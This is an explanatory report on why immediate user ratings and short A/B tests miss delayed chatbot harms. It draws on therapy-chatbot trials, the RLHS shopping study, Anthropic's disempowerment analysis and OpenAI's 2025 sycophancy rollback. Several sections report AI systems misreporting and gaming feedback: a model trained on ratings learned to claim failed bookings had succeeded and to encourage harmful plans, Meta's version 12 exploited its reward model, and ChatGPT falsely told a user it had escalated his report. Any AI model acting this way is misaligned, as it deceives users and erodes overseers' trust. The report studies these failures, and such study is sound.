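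The same researchers had a second sample of 680 lost patients aged up to 24 in five other countries, whom tracers sought by text message, phone and home visit. Overall, 13.4% of those they found had died, compared with 12.6% of patients who had stayed in care, but the countries differed widely. In one country, 41.9% of the traced patients had died, compared with 7.7% of those in care. In another, 30.6% of the traced patients had died, compared with 63.8% of those in care. Nyakato and colleagues warn against applying a correction from one region to another, and a developer would have at least as much reason to be wary of using a figure from a different product.

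The comparison with HIV is also limited because death ends a patient's clinic visits, whereas most harms a chatbot can cause leave the person able to keep using it. After her tax bill in November, Nora could still have asked the same chatbot how to appeal.

### Who drops out of digital therapy?

Trials of online mental health programmes provide closer evidence, because participants can stop at any time and often do. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 randomised trials of therapy chatbots, all published before ChatGPT appeared. About 22% of the people given a chatbot dropped out. The rate was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones.

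People with a chatbot were also more likely to drop out than people in the comparison groups, although in the shorter trials the difference could have been due to chance. *Evaluation of Two Web-Based Interventions (REMOTION and Res-Up!)*, a 2026 trial of two online programmes for Germans waiting for psychotherapy, had a much larger gap, with about 64% of participants dropping out of the treatment groups and 34% out of the control group. With losses this uneven, the remaining treatment and control participants may no longer be alike, even though the researchers assigned them at random.

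Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, examined 6,701 people who took an eight-week online course for anxiety and depression at an Australian clinic. At the end, 36% did not fill in the questionnaire despite emails and phone calls, including 10% of those who had completed all five lessons and 95% of those who had completed just one. People who did few lessons also tended to improve less. Statistical methods that ignored both how many lessons people had completed and how ill they were at the start underestimated the missing participants' symptoms by as much as 39%.

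That 39% comes from comparing statistical models. Nobody traced the missing people, and some of them may have recovered. Of the 21 participants who left the trial in *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts*, three did so because their symptoms had gone and two because they had entered a psychiatric hospital. Others had no time or didn't find the programme useful, and eight gave no reason. A student quoted in *Use of tailoring features and reasons for dropout* soon felt very well and stopped the online course, while another got worse and went to a psychologist. *Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention* (Lawler, Earley and colleagues, 2021) also cites growing evidence that people don't always need to finish a course to benefit from it.

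Some trials lose far fewer people. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* reviewed 13 randomised trials and found that most were missing about 10% of their data, though one had a dropout rate of 72%. The reviewers considered the smaller losses harmless because a statistical test (Little's test) suggested that they were random. But the test can only check whether dropping out is related to something the researchers recorded, such as a participant's age or first questionnaire. It can't rule out that people left because of how they felt at the end, since the researchers have no record of that.

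Losses were also uneven in a small trial that included ChatGPT. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147 adults who were assigned to an AI therapy app, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Dropout was substantially higher in the therapy-app group, although the difference between the three groups could have been due to chance. In the therapy-app group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The researchers based their main analysis on everyone they had assigned, because the people who finished may have been those the app suited best.

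### When an A/B test loses users

An A/B test begins with two comparable groups, but they can stop being comparable once people leave. Suppose a developer gives each of two versions to 1,000 users. With version 1, 100 users are dissatisfied but nobody quits, so 90% of its users are satisfied. With version 2, 200 users are dissatisfied and 150 of them quit. Of the 850 who remain, 800 are satisfied, or 94%. The worse version scores higher because most of its dissatisfied users quit and are no longer counted.

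*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon et al., 2026) simulates this problem for a streaming service that puts an advertisement between streams. The researchers took real click records from 41,768 users and assumed that people would click more at first and then learn to ignore the advertisements, while some would get annoyed and leave. In the first week, the change seemed to increase clicks. In the long run, it made almost no difference to clicks per remaining user, but the service's expected total clicks fell because it had fewer users. Since the researchers chose how many people would leave, the simulation shows how the mistake arises but not how common it is.

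A developer can guard against this by comparing how many users each version loses. OpenAI already looks at patterns of use in its A/B tests, and in the example above it would probably notice the 150 missing users. But it still wouldn't know whether they left because they were angry or because they had finished what they came to do.

Departures also change a product's mix of users over time. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, analyses a model in which new users keep arriving and existing ones keep leaving, and the mix eventually settles. A new recommendation algorithm changes who stays, so the mix must settle again. An A/B test run soon after the change measures the algorithm before this has happened, so its results can mislead even if the test itself is fair.

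### Heavy users in short tests

A test misses users who don't show up while it is running. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, describe a website with 200 users. Half are heavy users who visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them heavy users, although heavy users are only half of the total. *Improved prediction of future user activity in online A/B testing* (2024) also notes that the most active users are over-represented early in a test.

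Someone who visits on any given day with probability x has a probability of 1 − (1 − x)^k of appearing in a test of k days. Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot every day and another 100 use it about once a month. A week-long test would include all the daily users but only about 21 of the monthly ones, so daily users would make up 83% of the sample. If a new version helped every daily user and hurt every monthly user, the test would find that 83% of people were better off, when the correct figure is 50%. Extending the test to two weeks would only lower the figure to 72%. Wang and colleagues prove that when a product has many very occasional users, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias.

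One proposed correction is to leave out each day of the test in turn, measure how much the result changes, and use this to estimate what a much longer test would have found. In a simulated two-week test, this cut the average error from about 7% of the true effect to less than 1%. But the correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. That assumption fails if the version harms people and they stop visiting, which is the case a safety team would care about.

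Counting too many heavy users can exaggerate some harms. People who come to depend on a chatbot will probably use it daily, so a short test will include nearly all of them, and their problems may look more common among users than they are. The test is more likely to miss harm to someone who asks one important question a year.

These biases may not change many product decisions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, and the participants listed the over-representation of active users as an unsolved problem. But most thought that changes that look good in a short test rarely turn out to be bad later. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision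 after two months 95% of the time.

Some exceptions took much longer than two months to appear. Facebook once weakened its filters against low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, partly because companies tend to run long tests only on their most important changes. In these tests, platforms also mostly measure outcomes on their own sites, such as activity and revenue. The agreement between two weeks and two months of Netflix data is good evidence about viewing habits, but little evidence about harms like Nora's, which happen outside the platform.

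## Do users' immediate ratings agree with their later judgements?

Nora's thumbs-up in March was an *immediate rating*, given before she knew the consequences. A *hindsight rating* is the same user's judgement after learning how things turned out. Nobody asked Nora for one after the tax bill came. If the two ratings usually agreed, developers could lose track of users early and still know roughly how well their models' answers had served them.

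### A shopping experiment

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected immediate and later ratings from the same people. In their shopping task, only the chatbot is given the features of three products. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can question the chatbot before buying one product or none. The customer's score, which Liang and colleagues call true utility, is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

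The researchers trained small language models for the task using 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the conversation with the better service. For one set of chatbots, it chose straight after the conversations, which imitates the usual method of training on human preferences, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the other set, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution.

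Training on immediate ratings produced chatbots that simulated customers rated highly even though the chatbots served them badly. One version of Llama-2-7B averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. Since a customer's utility can't be lower than −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought an unsuitable product. Training the same model on simulated hindsight raised the average utility to 0.18.

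Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people, with half using each version. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
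|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings differ by only 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance. One chatbot left far fewer customers with regrets, but a developer who compared only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer it.

Among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot, higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility (p = 0.0005), but among users of the other chatbot there was no detectable relationship (p = 0.47). How well immediate ratings track true utility therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, even if the users are similar.

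### Why raised expectations earn good ratings

At the end of a conversation, users can only rate advice by what they expect to happen. Suppose a piece of advice is worth V to the user if it works. Let q be the real probability that it works and q′ the user's estimate of that probability when the conversation ends. The advice is worth qV on average, but the immediate rating reflects q′V. Better advice raises both q and q′. Giving the same advice in a more confident tone raises only q′, but training on immediate ratings rewards both changes equally.

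In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 model and claimed it had 8K, although the listing didn't specify the resolution. The customer bought it. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the $1,438 model, which had 8K.

Simulated hindsight removes the reward for false confidence because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's underlying model, average utility was still positive, at 0.12.

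They also prove that, if later outcomes count for less, hindsight ratings get closer to a user's true interests as the period of simulated outcomes gets longer. If each month counts for 10% less than the month before, for example, 90% of the total weight falls after the first month, 28% after the first year and 8% after the second. A rating at the end of the first month could then miss most of what matters to the user.

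The experiment has several limits. Both language models are small and old by current standards, and larger models that developers train to be honest may mislead customers much less. The participants weren't spending their own money, and a single fact about the product settled whether they had chosen well, which wouldn't be true of advice about a marriage. The typical participant finished in under five minutes, so the study measured the effect of learning the outcome, without the months in which a real user might forget the advice or blame something else. The use of simulated customers to train the chatbots is probably a smaller problem, because in a separate check the simulated customers' preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios tested.

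### What Claude users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm without question that a user's partner is manipulative, tell the user they must leave, or write the break-up message.

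The harm is called "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user truly values or did afterwards, and the partner may really be manipulative. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent, and called these cases "actualized".

The frequencies in the table come from the 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations, and the approval figures come from 563,612 other conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave about 80% of the rated conversations a thumbs-up.

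| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

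Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. The higher approval was consistent across subjects, so it isn't simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously than coding help.

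Approval fell well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. Some had sent a former partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. This resembles the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 in the shopping experiment, but it is weaker evidence that people change their minds, because Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and didn't ask the same users to rate an answer twice. They also identified many of the cases by users' expressions of regret. People who regret following advice are likely to give it a thumbs-down, so some of the fall results from how the cases were selected.

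Anthropic's blog post about the study reports the same fall in approval for value judgements and actions. It omits the fact that the random sample contained no detected cases of actualized value-judgement distortion. The fall for value judgements comes entirely from cases in the rated sample, whose number the paper doesn't give. The finding about actions has more support, because signs of such harm also appeared in roughly 270 of the randomly chosen conversations.

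False beliefs were the exception. Users who seemed to have adopted and acted on them still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. The value of a hindsight rating depends on what the user has learned in the meantime. Buyers in the shopping experiment changed their ratings because the researchers told them what they had bought. Someone who wrongly believes that colleagues are spying on them may never be corrected, and might give another thumbs-up if the developer asked again a year later.

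Like OpenAI's search for worsening moods, the study could detect regret only if the user expressed it within the same conversation, not in a new chat or to a friend. Sharma and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated how often harm occurred. But errors by the AI model that classified the conversations could have inflated the estimate. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 10,000 would account for more than half of the apparent cases involving actions.

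Experiments can show more directly whether agreeable answers change what people do. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, who compared 11 models with human advisers and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. It reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Participants preferred the validating answers, even though these answers changed how they judged their own responsibility and whether they intended to repair a conflict. Only the user can rate an answer, and the other person in the conflict might have rated it very differently.

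### What happens when ratings train the model

Developers can also use ratings to decide which answers a model should give more often, which changes what the ratings mean. Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer to payroll questions like Nora's. Users approve of 30% of the confusing answers, 70% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong but reassuring ones. In each round of training, the developer keeps only the approved answers and trains the chatbot to give the three kinds in the same proportions as they appear among those answers.

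| Rounds of training | Confusing | Correct | Wrong but reassuring | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 3 | 4% | 82% | 14% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 49% | 51% | 80% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 93% | 89% |

The first few rounds help because they remove most of the confusing answers and make correct answers more common. After that, the chatbot gets worse while approval keeps rising. The ratings also become misleading about individual answers. At the start, a thumbs-up raises the probability that an answer is correct from 60% to 74%. After ten rounds, it lowers that probability from 49% to 43%, because nearly all the remaining bad answers are ones that users like.

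The numbers are invented, and real developers use other signals that might stop the process early. But the example shows why the timing of a rating matters. If users rated the answers after the tax office had ruled, the wrong answers would lose most of their approval and training would remove them too.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this process by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned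 to encourage them.

The researchers then changed the second task so that only a small share of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and gave the chatbot background information that hinted at which users these were. Even when they were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. This would be hard to see in average ratings. If those 2% went from never approving to always approving and nobody else changed, overall approval would rise by just two percentage points, which would look like a small improvement. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

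Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how often real users' ratings would reward it. They also call one of their other set-ups unrealistic. But they showed that a model can learn to deceive without anyone intending it when deception earns better ratings.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences because signals from users were noisy. They think it is still an open question how to use those signals well as a direct reward.

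Even the annotators' preferences became a less reliable guide when Meta optimised its models too strongly for them. A reward model, which predicts such preferences, rated version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users. Successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. Yet in a seven-day A/B test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards treated scores above 65% as a warning.

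Meta caught this problem within a week because it made people use the product less. An answer that increased use for a week but harmed people a year later would have passed the same test. Excessive flattery can therefore look like success, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 had also done well in its A/B test.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a more favourable view of user feedback. It describes a video recommendation system and argues that real users' reactions are harder to exploit than a model's predictions of them. In an A/B test, training on real reactions increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. This is a reason to prefer real reactions to predicted ones, but it provides little evidence about delayed effects, such as whether users later regret the extra viewing, because watch time is also a short-term measure.

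Models like Claude are also shaped by more than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. Giving it more replies to choose from didn't substantially change how often it chose a disempowering one. The preference model therefore didn't have the strong bias towards disempowering replies that the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either.

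*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers find it hard to replace short-term ratings. Data on delayed outcomes are scarce and noisy, and it is often unclear which answer caused an outcome. Even if the developer learned of Nora's tax bill, it would have to connect the bill with one of the hundreds of answers she received that spring. Ratings are plentiful and already linked to particular conversations, so developers tend to train on them.

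### Plain failures and willing deference

For many faults, the user's immediate judgement is correct. Meta's characters sometimes replied in English to people writing in Hindi. Nie and colleagues collected such failures from live conversations and used them in training, which cut the rate from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult examples. Unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% of replies on prompts from real users. Users can recognise both faults at once, so the developer would learn almost nothing more by waiting a year.

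Immediate ratings can also be too harsh. If the chatbot had told Nora that she must employ her assistants and pay the tax, she might have clicked thumbs-down, even though the advice could have saved her from a penalty. Anderson and colleagues point out that people trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things. A developer who relied on immediate ratings would underestimate the benefit of such advice, and training a model on those ratings would make the advice rarer.

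Some users approve of a chatbot deciding for them because they want it to. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, and that the high approval of disempowering conversations may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer. In one of their invented conversations, a tired user who hasn't eaten by 1 pm and has a report due at 5 pm asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives similar advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first reply higher, as many people would, although the researchers' system classed it as disempowering.

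A thumbs-up from this user looks the same as one from someone who will later regret having handed over a decision. A survey some weeks later might reveal the difference, at least if the user has found out what happened. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose in advance whether the assistant should carry out their requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, with the right to overrule it. Users would then defer deliberately, but this wouldn't have protected Nora, who was willing to rely on the chatbot's answer only because she thought it was correct.

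## What did OpenAI believe about ChatGPT's effects in 2025, and what changed its view?

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received strange emails from ChatGPT users. The company didn't publish an estimate of how many users showed signs of severe mental distress until late October. In its posts, OpenAI described part of what happened in between. The *New York Times* reported much of the rest after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted.

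| 2025 | What OpenAI could see | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Emails from users about extraordinary conversations | ChatGPT was behaving in a new way | Altman asked colleagues to look into it |
| April, before the update | A/B testers liked the new version, but some expert testers felt it was off | The users' approval counted for more | Released the update |
| Late April | Public complaints about flattery | The update was too sycophantic | Restored the March version |
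| August | Reports of delusions, then the Raine lawsuit | GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion, and safeguards can weaken in long chats | Made the less flattering GPT-5 the default and promised more safeguards |
| October | A sample of conversations and tests of the model's replies | It had mitigated the serious mental health issues | Updated GPT-5 and announced looser restrictions |

The users who sent the emails in March felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human being ever had, and they believed it was helping them grasp how the universe works, so the emails didn't look like complaints. Altman passed them on to some of his colleagues, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar". But OpenAI couldn't tell how many other users were having such conversations, because its investigators were still looking for fraud and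 other abuse, not for self-harm or distress.

### The April update

That spring, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, then the default model, and chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on real users. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too extravagantly.

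Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in May that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had felt the model was "slightly off". It said it had launched the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

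Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also included thumbs ratings among its measures, so if users' preference for agreement had distorted training, the test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

Users exposed the fault within a weekend. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained that the model's flattery was absurd. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Anyone could recognise the fault from a single reply, and ChatGPT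 had 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI quickly acknowledged, in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the May post it also promised to treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to consider letting volunteers try some models early. These reforms addressed the decision to release HH, and if they had been in force in April, the tone team's doubts might well have stopped the release.

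### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, and it probably was more balanced than HH. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. According to the *Times*, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

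HH was in use for about five days, but GPT-4o remained the default model for more than three months after the rollback, until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Over the spring and summer, some people spent many hours a day with ChatGPT and came to believe that they could talk to spirits or were living in a computer simulation. The effects lasted a few hours for some and weeks or months for others.

The end of the complaints about HH was good evidence that OpenAI had removed the most obvious flattery, but poor evidence about slower effects. Users who begin to believe something false because a chatbot keeps agreeing with them don't see the agreement as a fault, and OpenAI had monitored HH for only two days before deciding to withdraw it. At the time, Fortune (2025) quoted the software developer Simon Willison, who worried that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only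 to make them feel good. The weekend of public ridicule that revealed the flattery couldn't show whether people were making such decisions.

HH also can't explain the best-known cases. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, and Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, had his crisis in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI would have missed both cases if it had looked only for harm from HH, the version it had publicly disowned.

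### Brooks and the unused classifiers

Brooks had no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics, that the world's digital infrastructure was in danger and that its fate depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he spent about 300 hours on the conversation. That is around 14 hours a day, and a count of people who return daily would have made him look very satisfied with ChatGPT. He eventually stopped believing these things with the help of Google's chatbot Gemini, whose conversations OpenAI can't see.

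Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, got Brooks's permission to study more than a million words of transcripts. He analyzed them with classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT on users' well-being and later made public. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

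OpenAI therefore had a tool that could detect what was happening to Brooks. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". But he ran the classifiers months after the conversation, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI was running them on live chats in May. It seems more likely that nobody was running them than that somebody saw the results and did nothing. Either way, a longer observation period wouldn't have solved the problem, because the evidence was already in the conversation while Brooks was having it.

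It is less certain how well the alarm would have worked, because the percentages come from one extreme conversation. If the classifiers also detected constant agreement in half of ordinary chats, they couldn't have distinguished Brooks from millions of people getting encouragement with their homework. OpenAI would then have needed to combine the classifiers with another measure, such as the number of hours he was spending.

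Brooks also tried to tell the company himself. He first asked ChatGPT to report what it had done, and it falsely told him that it had escalated the conversation and that OpenAI's staff would review it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automated systems have flagged a chat. A user who believed ChatGPT's reply would have stopped there, and OpenAI would never have received the report.

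Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When Brooks objected, a second reply explained that chatbots make mistakes and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anyone had understood. The admiring emails in March had reached the chief executive, who asked for an investigation. Brooks's report was much more informative, but it seems to have led to no action. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

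Some warnings dated back to 2020, when OpenAI's researchers looked into Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide AI companions. Many of its users fell in love with their companions, and some were distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Other employees had argued that adults should be free to do as they liked, and OpenAI eventually stopped working with Replika.

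In its May 2025 post, OpenAI said it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier. That could be true despite the warnings about Replika. The company knew some people become dependent on an AI companion, but it may not have expected so many people to treat a general assistant as one.

### What OpenAI acknowledged in August

OpenAI's view had begun to change before the Raine family sued. In June, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. In early August, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these cases rare and said it was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term. Landymore notes that the company had given the press the same prepared statement for more than a month before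 this acknowledgment.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month. It agreed with users less readily and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o found that it was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

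Matthew and Maria Raine filed their lawsuit on 26 August, four and a half months after their son Adam died. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but never stopped a conversation. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

The alleged scores illustrate how a system can flag individual messages and still miss a crisis. According to the complaint, 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50% confidence and only 23 above 90%. A company that acted only on messages above 90% would ignore 94% of those its system had flagged. A weekly count of this user's flagged messages would have shown roughly an eightfold rise. These allegations don't necessarily conflict with the *Times*'s finding that OpenAI wasn't searching for self-harm, because software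 can score messages without anyone using the scores to find people in danger.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing in November, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about risk factors that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A chat history can show what ChatGPT told him and whether it broke OpenAI's rules, but not what he would have done without ChatGPT, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

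On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. The company said it had learned this "over time" but did not say when. According to Fortune (2025), it also said that GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance.

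The *Times* attributes OpenAI's change of view to a combination of the study with MIT, the failed April update, and reports of troubling conversations. Altman concluded that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". The change began before the lawsuit, which came after the June presentation, the admission about GPT-4o and the release of GPT-5. OpenAI moved faster after the lawsuit, and within weeks it had announced a 120-day plan for new protections.

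### Had OpenAI solved the problem by October?

On 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax its restrictions in most cases. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that the company planned to give ChatGPT more personality and eventually allow erotica for verified adults. Keegan points out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that the 120-day plan was only a little over a month old.

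OpenAI had deployed the relevant update to GPT-5 on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Altman therefore had at most 11 days of evidence from the update's general use, about half the length of Brooks's crisis. That can be long enough to find out whether a model gives better replies, but not whether fewer people become ill, lose their jobs or cut themselves off from their families.

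The evidence that OpenAI published on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) was mostly about the model's replies. The company estimated that replies in real conversations broke its guidelines 65% less often on psychosis and mania than those of the mid-August version of GPT-5, and about 80% less often on emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the improvement is large enough that it's probably real.

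The same post contained OpenAI's first published estimates of how many users show signs of these problems in a given week. The last column lists the corresponding numbers of users, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
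| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The estimates established that very large numbers of vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, even if they were a tiny share of its users. Repeating the count with the same method would also show whether the numbers were rising or falling. But OpenAI warned that future figures might not be comparable, and Georgetown Law criticised it for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates.

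A snapshot like this can't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have had psychosis or suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To estimate its effect, OpenAI would need to know how often similar people who don't use it, or who use a different version, develop the same symptoms. OpenAI also published no estimate for the spring, when GG was the default, so the October figures can't show whether GPT-5 reduced the number of people in crisis.

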